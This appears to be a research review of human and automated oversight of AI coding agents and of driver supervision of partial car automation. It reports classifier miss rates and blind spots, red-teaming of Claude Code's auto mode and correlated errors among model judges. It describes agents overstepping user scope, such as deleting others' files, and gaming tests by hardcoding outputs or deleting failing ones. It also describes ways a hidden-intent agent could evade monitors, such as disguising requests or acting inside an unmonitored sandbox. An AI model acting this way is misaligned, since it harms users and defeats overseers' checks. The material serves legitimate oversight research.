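An agent can also express doubt about its own answers, with phrases such as "I'm not sure…". Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) studied such phrases in *Keeping Agents Honest*, through an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145, and argue that they motivate people to verify an answer. People who then checked the agent's explanation reported less trust and reliance than people who checked its sources, though they found the experience smoother. Lower reliance is an improvement only if the answer is wrong. Expressions of doubt also help only if they tend to accompany errors, and an agent may guess a price without expressing any doubt.

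People can combine their judgement with an AI's very well in some settings. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised 24 quiz matches with 23 expert players and 16 AI agents. Players sometimes delegated a question without seeing the AI's answer (387 decisions) and sometimes saw an answer and chose whether to adopt it (1,440 decisions). Teams of people and AI did better than either alone. Players missed a correct suggestion in 3.7% of opportunities and followed a misleading one in 1.5%.

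These players knew the subject, wanted to win and were judging short answers to questions they could attempt themselves. Few people who delegate a long task have all these advantages. Even the experts did much worse when an AI suggestion agreed with their own initial wrong answer, failing to take up a correct one 60.7% of the time. When a player and the AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was hardly better than chance at showing who was right.

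### Plans, actions, traces and results

The experiments give very different detection rates for different kinds of review.

| What people reviewed | What they caught | Were they looking for errors? | How common were errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan (Felder and colleagues) | Not measured | They judged whether the plan was ready | Not known |
| A single action (Anthropic) | 14% of dangerous commands | Not told to | One planted command per session |
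| An answer with its full trace (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 54% of wrong answers | Yes | Half of all answers |
| Their own finished report (Ma and colleagues) | None of 11 circular models | Not specifically | 11 of 15 models |

The experiments differed too much to show that traces work four times as well as permission prompts. The people reading traces knew that some answers were wrong and had five minutes for each. The testers had other work to do and met one dangerous command among many safe ones, conditions under which people also miss faults in cockpit simulators and weapons in luggage. The errors were also of different kinds, since a destructive command is visible in the prompt, while a circular model looks fine to anyone who doesn't understand how it works.

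Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, a far higher share than for permission prompts, so people may engage more with plans than with single actions. But users can also reject a plan simply because they have changed their minds.

Researchers have started to compare methods of oversight directly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites a working paper by Chen, Zhang and colleagues from the same year on oversight strategies for agents that operate computers. But none of the experiments described above randomly assigned people to see the same mistake in a plan, a prompt, a trace or a finished result. Such a comparison would also need to measure false alarms and the time people spent, since a method that catches more errors by making people reject good work may not be worth using.

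None of these experiments followed people for months as they worked on projects they cared about with an agent that rarely fails. Anthropic's testers and its classifier judged the commands separately, so the experiment can't show how people behave when they know a classifier has already approved an action. They might read the remaining prompts more carefully because there are fewer of them, or less carefully because they assume the classifier would have caught anything serious.

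## Tests of automated checks on agents

The classifier that caught 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment is one of three common kinds of automated check. A test suite runs a program and compares what it does with expected results written in advance. A classifier that screens actions compares what the agent is about to do with a list of rules and with the user's request. A critic or grader, usually a second AI model, compares finished work with the task description and with what it already knows. None of these checks compares the work with what the user actually wanted, because no program has access to that.

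### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is a Claude Code setting that replaces permission prompts with a classifier, which is itself a Claude model. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the order in which the software handles each action.

The system first applies the user's own rules, such as always allowing a particular test command. It ignores any rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code, since that would bypass the classifier. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, except for a few protected files. Everything else, mainly system commands and network requests, goes to the classifier.

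The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's earlier commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent's explanations could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and that the results could include web page text meant to manipulate it. But without them, the classifier's input doesn't show where some details came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the input doesn't show whether the agent found the job in a list or made it up.

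The first stage quickly decides whether to allow or block an action, and leans towards blocking. The model reasons through the case and decides again only if the first stage blocks the action. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cut that to 0.4%. But the second stage also let more harm through, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% among 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted.

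By default, the classifier blocks actions such as mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live systems and sending sensitive data elsewhere. It also enforces limits that users state in conversation, such as "don't push". However, the software condenses long conversations, which can remove the message that set the limit.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. In an unattended run, the agent continues without taking the blocked action.

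OpenAI's Codex has a similar check. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no approval. The checker approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

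### What auto mode misses

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic has also since changed the model behind the classifier. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

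Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier on deliberately hard cases. It shared some of them with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again. Across all the cases, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of that gain could have come from Anthropic seeing part of the material, but Apollo had held back other cases. On those, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. If the miss rate on the held-back cases also started at 12%, it ended just under 8%, so most of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar cases. These miss rates don't apply to ordinary work, because Apollo built the cases to defeat the classifier. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists what it means for a user to authorise an action among the questions that builders of such checks need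 to consider.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

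The comparison was not randomised. Auto mode was not yet the default, so its users had chosen it, perhaps for less risky work. People who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves would have kept manual approval for the work most likely to cause serious harm.

The flagging could also distort the result. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 24 of them with serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 auto mode sessions and 381 manual ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions are 2.4% and 6.3%, even though the two modes are equally safe. On the other hand, auto mode lets agents work longer without stopping, which gives them more chances to do harm in a session.

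The grading model had to decide whether the user had asked for the harmful action, which is the judgement the classifier most often gets wrong. If the grader also treats vague wording as permission, it counts the harm as requested and leaves it out. This mistake would probably hide more harm in auto mode sessions than in manual ones, because harmful actions in auto mode have usually already passed a classifier that interpreted the request generously. Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with the grades. Its experiment with planted commands is better evidence that auto mode is safer than approving actions out of habit.

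### Limits that nobody stated

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports far worse results for the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The tests used 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately vague requests. In one, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the checker approved the agent's attempt to delete somebody else's. In the original runs, the three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the answer key.

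The researchers then submitted the same actions again, with and without a sentence in the request that stated the limits.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, vague request | Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, vague request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
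| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. A more capable checker can't enforce such a rule either. With a stronger model, Codex's checker approved 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, up from 77. Claude Code's checker missed 1 of 24, down from 10, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and the software treats a refusal as a block.

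When the agents themselves received the stated limits and did the tasks again, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

The study also tested checkers with and without access to the results of commands. Even with the limits stated, checkers that saw only the commands missed 60% of the wrongful job cancellations, because a command that cancels a job contains the job's number but not its owner's name. Checkers that also saw the results missed 4%.

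The stated limits came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a user's own instructions often won't be. Claude Code's figures also rest on only 24 out-of-scope actions. Still, the choice of cases clearly matters a lot. Trębacz and colleagues report that an earlier version of Codex's checker stopped 90.3% of overeager actions in OpenAI's own artificial test. That test covered conspicuous dangers such as weakened security and irreversible operations, whereas deleting the wrong person's old files looks like routine tidying.

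### AI critics and reviewers

In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out faults in code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compares the critic with paid reviewers on code in which people had hidden bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about fifty minutes on each example. The critic caught substantially more of the bugs than the reviewers did, but it also reported some that didn't exist. Reviewers who started from its comments and deleted those they disagreed with caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

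Later experiments had mixed results on whether a person with AI help does better than either alone. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases in which one side had not responded. Those with an AI assistant generally did better than both unassisted people and the assistant alone, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which the AI was unsure. The AI's suggestions raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but there was no significant gain where it was wrong.

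How an AI's view is presented affects how much people rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who saw an AI's full assessment of a factual claim relied on it too much. Showing them two contrasting assessments seemed to reduce this overreliance.

Developers who use AI reviewers at work worry about false alarms, because people stop reading a reviewer's comments if they are often wrong. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI accepted a lower detection rate in return for fewer false alarms. Its reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes written entirely by Codex, and authors changed the code after 46% of those comments. The other 54% weren't necessarily wrong, since an author may ignore a correct comment. The figures also don't show how many faults the reviewer missed.

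*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) measures AI reviewers against the issues that human reviewers raised in 350 code changes. Eight leading models found between 15% and 31% of these issues. They did worse when given more of the surrounding code, whereas OpenAI's reviewer improved when it could search the code and run it. A reviewer may benefit from context it finds itself but be distracted by context chosen for it.

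Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured both missed faults and false alarms. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. Three Claude models reviewed 90 fixes that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed the tests of a standard benchmark, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later recheck.

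| Reviewer | Wrong fixes accepted, low effort | Wrong fixes accepted, high effort | Correct fixes rejected, high effort | Average cost of a review, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 of 55 (67%) | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 | 12 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 of 55 (65%) | 27 of 55 (49%) | 3 of 35 | 5 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 of 55 (78%) | 28 of 55 (51%) | 4 of 35 | 0.8 cents |

Of the Django fixes that pass the benchmark's tests, 83% are correct by the stricter tests. With Opus at high effort as a reviewer, 91% of the accepted fixes would be correct. That is a useful gain for twelve cents, but about one accepted fix in eleven would still be wrong.

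### Where tests mislead

The same benchmark shows how much a test suite can leave out. Shen and colleagues counted 14,446 fixes that passed its tests, and 2,682 of them (18.6%) failed stronger tests that other researchers wrote. People had screened the original tests for fairness, and developers of AI models have relied on them for years.

Tests can also be too strict. Shen and colleagues had a model judge whether each bug report required what the failing test checked. For 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, it judged that the report did not. Some tests required a particular name or wording that only the official fix used. The reviewers may therefore have been right to accept some of the fixes that count against them in the table. However, the model that judged the reports was also a Claude model, and no person has confirmed its judgements.

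An agent can also pass a test without doing the job. If the tests for a ticket calculator check the totals for three families, a program that stores those three totals will pass. An agent with access to the tests could also delete one that fails. Claude Code's classifier blocks this by default only for tests that guard security, so most tests are unprotected. Hiding some tests from the agent makes both tricks harder, but hidden tests still miss requirements that the test writer never considered, such as a discount for local residents.

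### How often models make the same mistake

A model that checks another model's work can find only the faults that the two don't share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when different companies had made them.

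This overlap also leads models to overrate related models. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong whenever their own answers were wrong.

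Taking a vote among several models helps less than the number of voters suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The standard was the majority opinion of 100 people. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

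k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. People disagree about many of the sentence pairs, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings.

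How often models make the same mistakes varies by subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models did worse than the best model alone (84.3% against 90.5%). *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 17 models failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. For each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models answered correctly.

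Choosing a checker from another company seems an obvious remedy, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that it made little difference. If two checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues measured ρ for pairs of openly available models that judged the same statements, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. The average ρ was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for mixed pairs, whose models came from different families. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors, replacing a same-family pair with a mixed pair would lower the share that both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the same-family pair but halving one checker's miss rate would lower it to 6.3%. In the experiment, both models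 accepted the same false statement 9.8% of the time in same-family pairs and 8.9% of the time in mixed pairs. When the researchers read the models' judgements another way, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

### Whether a similar checker moves the problem or reduces it

On one view, a second model only moves the problem of trust, because a principal who couldn't judge the agent's work now has to judge the checker's. The findings on shared errors support this view and suggest that the problem grows as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier study of four oversight games in which every method worked less often as the overseen system became stronger. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. An agent that hid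 its intentions could also make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where OpenAI's action checker doesn't monitor actions.

The opposing argument is that a checker has a different job from the agent, even if both are the same model. An agent under pressure to finish a task tends to treat an approval step as an obstacle, while a checker has no task to finish. Finding a fault is also often easier than writing something without one. OpenAI's reviewer caught a large share of known serious faults using a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. The test included only faults that people had already confirmed, so it provides little evidence about subtler ones. A checker's detection rate is also easier to measure than a person's, because a company can run a thousand planted faults through a classifier after every update but could hardly do the same with its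 staff.

The second case is stronger for faults that a checker has the information to recognise. Given the correlation found within model families, a second checker that misses 20% of errors overall still catches about half of those the first one missed. But no checker, similar or different, can determine that a user meant only their own files. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, one sentence from the user helped far more than a better model.

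People can also cancel the gain in safety by delegating more. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers let through about eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier. Someone who switched from carelessly approving commands to using auto mode, and then had agents do eight times as much of the same work, would let through about as many dangerous commands as before. Among Anthropic's business customers, those who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, far less than the eightfold increase that would cancel the benefit.

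## Road studies of drivers who use partial automation

A driver using a Level 2 system, which controls steering and speed, must still watch the road, and researchers have filmed drivers for weeks at a time to see whether they do. Much of this work comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by American car insurers, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The two groups lent volunteers cars with cameras inside, to use as their own for about a month.

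### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

In the first of these studies, ten people drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down behind other cars, and ten drove a Volvo S90 that also had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that adds steering. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported that the Evoque drivers were more likely to look at or pick up a phone when cruise control was on. After a month with Pilot Assist, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as they were at the start. They were also over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

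The researchers later found errors in how they had coded the Volvo footage. They recoded it, raised the two figures to 3 and 17, and withdrew the Evoque results, which had not gone through the same checks.

The figure of 17 rests on very little driving. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) analysed the same ten drivers again, along with 19 others. In the last two weeks, the ten used Pilot Assist on motorways for about an hour between them, and had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that time, or less than four minutes. The 95% confidence interval for the 17 runs from 3 to 88. The correction describes the 17 as a comparison with the start of the study, but in the later paper it is a comparison with manual driving. The odds of driving hands-free with Pilot Assist were about ten times as high in the last two weeks as in the first two.

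Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so Reagan and colleagues divided the 29 drivers into three groups. The table shows how much of their motorway driving time the drivers spent on activities that occupy the eyes and hands, such as using a phone, adjusting the car's controls or eating.

| Drivers | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Total hours with Pilot Assist |
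|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates (10) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 2.6 |
| Between the updates (10) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 3.0 |
| After both updates (9) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 25.9 |

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) summarises the results as showing that all three groups did distracting things more often with Pilot Assist than without it. For the 20 drivers who took part before the second update, this was true only in the second half of the month. In the first two weeks, they were distracted about half as much with Pilot Assist as without it. Over the whole month, both groups were distracted for about 11% of their time with Pilot Assist, compared with 14% and 12% when driving manually. Their results are better evidence that people relax as they get used to a system than that the system distracts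 them from the start.

The nine drivers who took part after both updates provide most of the data. While using Pilot Assist, they spent about a third of their time on other activities throughout the month. The software may not be the reason, because the researchers had recruited these nine for their motorway mileage, and the drivers' training put more emphasis on the system's benefits. Even for them, the difference from manual driving was statistically significant only in the first two weeks.

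### Learning the timing of Autopilot's reminders

Level 2 systems usually remind drivers who seem to have stopped paying attention. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how people respond to these reminders over time. Fourteen people, twelve of them men, drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before. They drove 12,161 miles with Tesla's Level 2 system, Autopilot, and received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles.

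Autopilot relied on a sensor that detects turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no force for a while, the central screen silently showed a message and a flashing blue light. The driver could stop this reminder by nudging the wheel or turning a dial on it. If the driver did neither, the car began to sound warnings, usually after about 15 seconds. As a last resort, the car slowed down, and Autopilot became unavailable for the rest of the trip.

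| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a silent reminder | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Time to put a hand on the wheel, if both were off | 2.77 seconds | 2.81 seconds |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The video shows that drivers became less attentive between week 1 and week 4. Around the silent reminders, they spent more of their time with both hands off the wheel (up 33 percentage points), looking away from the road (up 9 points) and doing things unrelated to driving (up 9 points). They also took their hands off again about a second sooner once a reminder stopped. A carmaker that looked only at the escalated warnings and the length of the reminders would conclude that drivers had become more attentive.

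The drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the car made a noise. They could read a message until the blue light flashed, nudge the wheel and go back to reading. They now rarely let a reminder escalate, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel still took just as long to put one back as they had in the first week. Mueller and colleagues nevertheless describe the change as learning to respond faster.

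The sensor measured whether drivers complied with the reminders but could not detect whether they were watching the road, so a nudge from someone reading a phone counted the same as one from someone who had just checked the mirrors. Drivers sometimes nudged the wheel with a knee. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that people trained to think "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do that.

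The sensor also made the opposite mistake in about half of the silent reminders, when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect it. The reminders drew drivers' eyes away from traffic because they appeared on the central screen. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a silent reminder and 56% during it.

Drivers lost Autopilot for the rest of a trip nine times in the first week and once in the fourth, which may mean the penalty deterred some misuse. But 12 of the 16 cases involved the same driver, so they are weak evidence about other drivers. The researchers coded behaviour only around reminders, so they could not tell how much drivers watched the road at other times.

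### Where drivers look

Some of the same MIT researchers had earlier recorded where Tesla drivers looked just before and after switching Autopilot off. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) covers 290 such moments in ordinary motorway driving, none of them emergencies. Before switching off, drivers looked at the road less, and at things unrelated to driving more, than they did afterwards. With Autopilot on, 22% of their glances down or towards the centre of the dashboard lasted more than two seconds. In manual driving the figure was 4%, according to *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds*. Drivers did not make up for these long glances by looking at the road for longer in between.

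This change doesn't seem to need weeks of experience or even a long drive. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* followed 16 Tesla owners and found that they looked down more and drove hands-free more immediately after turning Autopilot on. They may have turned it on because they had already decided to do something else, unlike Mackworth's volunteers, who became less accurate as they tired of watching.

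Looking away from the road matters most when the system stops working without warning. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) found that when the automation switched itself off, drivers glanced at the road for shorter periods and looked back and forth between the road and the instruments, probably to find out what had happened, so they were reading a display when they had to start steering.

An earlier MIT study, by contrast, reported that Autopilot users remained highly vigilant. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* criticises how the researchers collected their data and the lead researcher's evident fondness for Tesla. These criticisms are reasons to be cautious about the result, but they aren't evidence that the drivers were inattentive.

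### Why watching can be harder than driving

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity supported by North American motoring clubs, paid for a study that at first seems to contradict the others. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) trained 30 people who were new to partial automation and tested them on two motorways. Each person then took home one of five cars and commuted in it for six to eight weeks before a second test.

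During the tests, drivers responded as quickly as they could to small vibrations. People respond more slowly when something else occupies their minds, so the delay measures mental workload. On a straight motorway, drivers at first took an average of 431 milliseconds when driving manually and 476 with automation on, so automation had apparently made driving more demanding. After the weeks of practice, the gap on that road had shrunk from 45 milliseconds to 20. On a winding mountain motorway, it hardly changed (48 milliseconds before, 45 after).

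Strayer and colleagues suggest that drivers may pay more attention to the road with automation than without it. The delays in drivers' responses can't confirm this, because a driver puzzling over the dashboard display would also respond slowly. Recordings of the drivers' brain activity showed no significant difference in workload or visual engagement between automated and manual driving.

One explanation for these results is that supervising a car properly is hard work and people gradually do less of it. In the tests, a researcher sat in the car and the drivers had little to do except watch. On their own commutes, the same drivers received more warnings as the weeks went by and reported feeling more comfortable letting their minds wander. The extra warnings make it more likely that the gap on the straight road shrank because the drivers were supervising less, though they could also have become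 better at it. However, most of the cars based their warnings on the steering wheel, so some drivers may have received more warnings only because they held it less.

The AAA study also raises a problem for the other road studies. Drivers choose when to use automation, and these drivers used it less in heavy traffic and bad weather. They might not have texted in those conditions anyway, so comparing automated driving with the driving they chose to do manually can make automation look more distracting than it is. Strayer and colleagues therefore asked each driver to drive manually one day a week. Drivers texted more when using automation than when they chose to drive manually, but not significantly more than on the days they were required to drive manually. They did listen to the radio more with automation than on those days.

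Phone use rose every week, whether or not the automation was on. Some of the growing distraction in the Volvo and Tesla studies may therefore come from drivers getting used to a borrowed car. Reagan and colleagues compared Pilot Assist with manual driving that drivers had chosen, so their results have the same weakness.

### Five minutes of instruction

Carmakers could try to keep drivers watching the road by explaining the system better. In 2026, researchers in Japan reported an experiment in which 55 people with no experience of Level 2 systems supervised one for 15 minutes in a driving simulator. Before the drive, some were told only that they had to watch the road and take over when alerted. Others were also told how the system senses its surroundings, or in what conditions it might fail.

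Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 54 at the start to 58 after the briefing and 69 after a few minutes of uneventful practice driving. It then stayed about the same through the main drive. The kind of briefing did not significantly affect trust or how much mind-wandering people reported.

People whose trust rose more also reported more mind-wandering, but the link was weak (a correlation of 0.30, or about 9% of the differences between people). The researchers asked about mind-wandering only once, at the end, so they can't show that attention fell as trust rose. People inclined to daydream may also have been inclined to trust the car.

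At the end of the drive, the car in front braked hard. People who had learned how the system worked took over in a median of 2.1 seconds, compared with 2.8 for those who had learned its limits and 2.7 for those with the minimal briefing. Only the difference between the two fuller briefings was statistically significant. The warnings about limits mostly concerned conditions such as rain and fog, but the simulated weather was good, so drivers may have been waiting for signs of trouble that did not appear.

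### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Investigators have cited driver inattention in several fatal crashes involving partial automation. Researchers compare large numbers of cars with and without the technology to find out whether it makes crashes more or less common overall.

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, uses claims from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. HLDI reported early evidence that Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, was preventing crashes, but later results did not support this. IIHS (2024) reports that Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking and collision warnings had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, and that ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. BMW's system also had no significant benefit beyond the car's other safety features.

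Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then examined police reports from 17 states, which record the type of crash and the road. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist ran into the car in front 62% less often than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features. Rogues with emergency braking, collision warnings and adaptive cruise control did so 54% less often, so steering assistance seemed to add something. But the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for the system, and it was greatest in the dark. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights, which probably explains part of the difference.

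These data don't show that partial automation is harmless either. Neither the insurers nor the police recorded whether the system was on when a crash happened, and most owners use it only occasionally. The Volvo drivers who took part between the two updates used Pilot Assist for about a tenth of their time on motorways. If a system doubled crash risk during a tenth of all driving, the overall crash rate would rise by about 10%, and a difference in headlights could hide an increase that small. The cars in these comparisons date from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better or worse.

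Cars that need no supervision have a much clearer record. In July 2026, IIHS reported that Waymo's driverless vehicles had crash rates 68% lower than those of human drivers.

### Cameras that watch the driver

A camera that tracks the driver's head or eyes gets closer to measuring attention than a steering wheel sensor does. The Model 3s in the Tesla study had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it to check attention.

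InsuranceNewsNet's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* describes how IIHS tested the safeguards of 14 Level 2 systems. Engineers covered the camera, hid the driver's face, looked down and took their hands off the wheel. For hands-free systems, they also held a foam block the size of a phone. A good system should not switch on in these conditions, or should sound an alert if it is already on. None of the 14 passed every test, though Ford's came very close.

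The systems also differed in how quickly they reacted when the driver looked away. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, Lexus's Teammate gave visible and audible alerts after four seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16 seconds. Seven systems did not combine two kinds of alert within the first 15 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 125 metres in four seconds and nearly half a kilometre in 15.

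These tests measure how a car reacts when an engineer deliberately looks away, not whether owners of cars with better cameras watch the road more or crash less. Tesla drivers adapted to the timing of a wheel sensor within weeks, and drivers could learn to glance up just often enough to avoid a camera's warnings. Mueller and colleagues point out that no system on the market can detect what a driver is thinking, so a camera may register a driver as attentive when they are looking at the road but thinking about something else.

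## Usage records, surveys and fieldwork on people who delegate to agents

Researchers can film a driver's eyes. The companies that run AI agents have records of far more people, but mostly of what they click.

### What an approval rate can show

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. It took the 97% as a sign that many people approve by reflex, though it also said most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

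Both careful and careless reviewers can approve 97% of an agent's requests. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times, and 30 of the requests are dangerous and should be refused. A reviewer who refuses those 30 and allows the rest approves 97%. So does a reviewer who reads nothing and refuses 3% at random, which would stop about one of the 30. To tell the two reviewers apart, researchers have to know which requests were dangerous, as Anthropic did in its experiment with planted commands.

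People may not read plans more carefully than permission prompts, even though they reject plans more often. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and judge who had made each decision. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Because a plan is mainly about what to do and a permission prompt is about how, people would probably reject more plans than prompts even if they read both with equal care.

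Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some commands automatically. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or JavaScript program, which is close to allowing everything. The 97% approval rate therefore excludes many of the users who find prompts most tiresome and many of the most routine commands. Excluding them should raise the rejection rate for the remaining prompts, yet users still reject only 3%.

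*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier approval rate of 93% for the same product. If the two figures are comparable, the share of rejections has more than halved. Agents may have become better at proposing sensible actions, users may have become less careful, or the product may have attracted different users. Anthropic's summary doesn't separate these explanations, and outsiders can't examine the underlying records.

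### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's study from February 2026, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, looked at how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's stop.)

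Anthropic thinks people learn a better way to supervise. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which takes less effort but may require better judgment about when to check.

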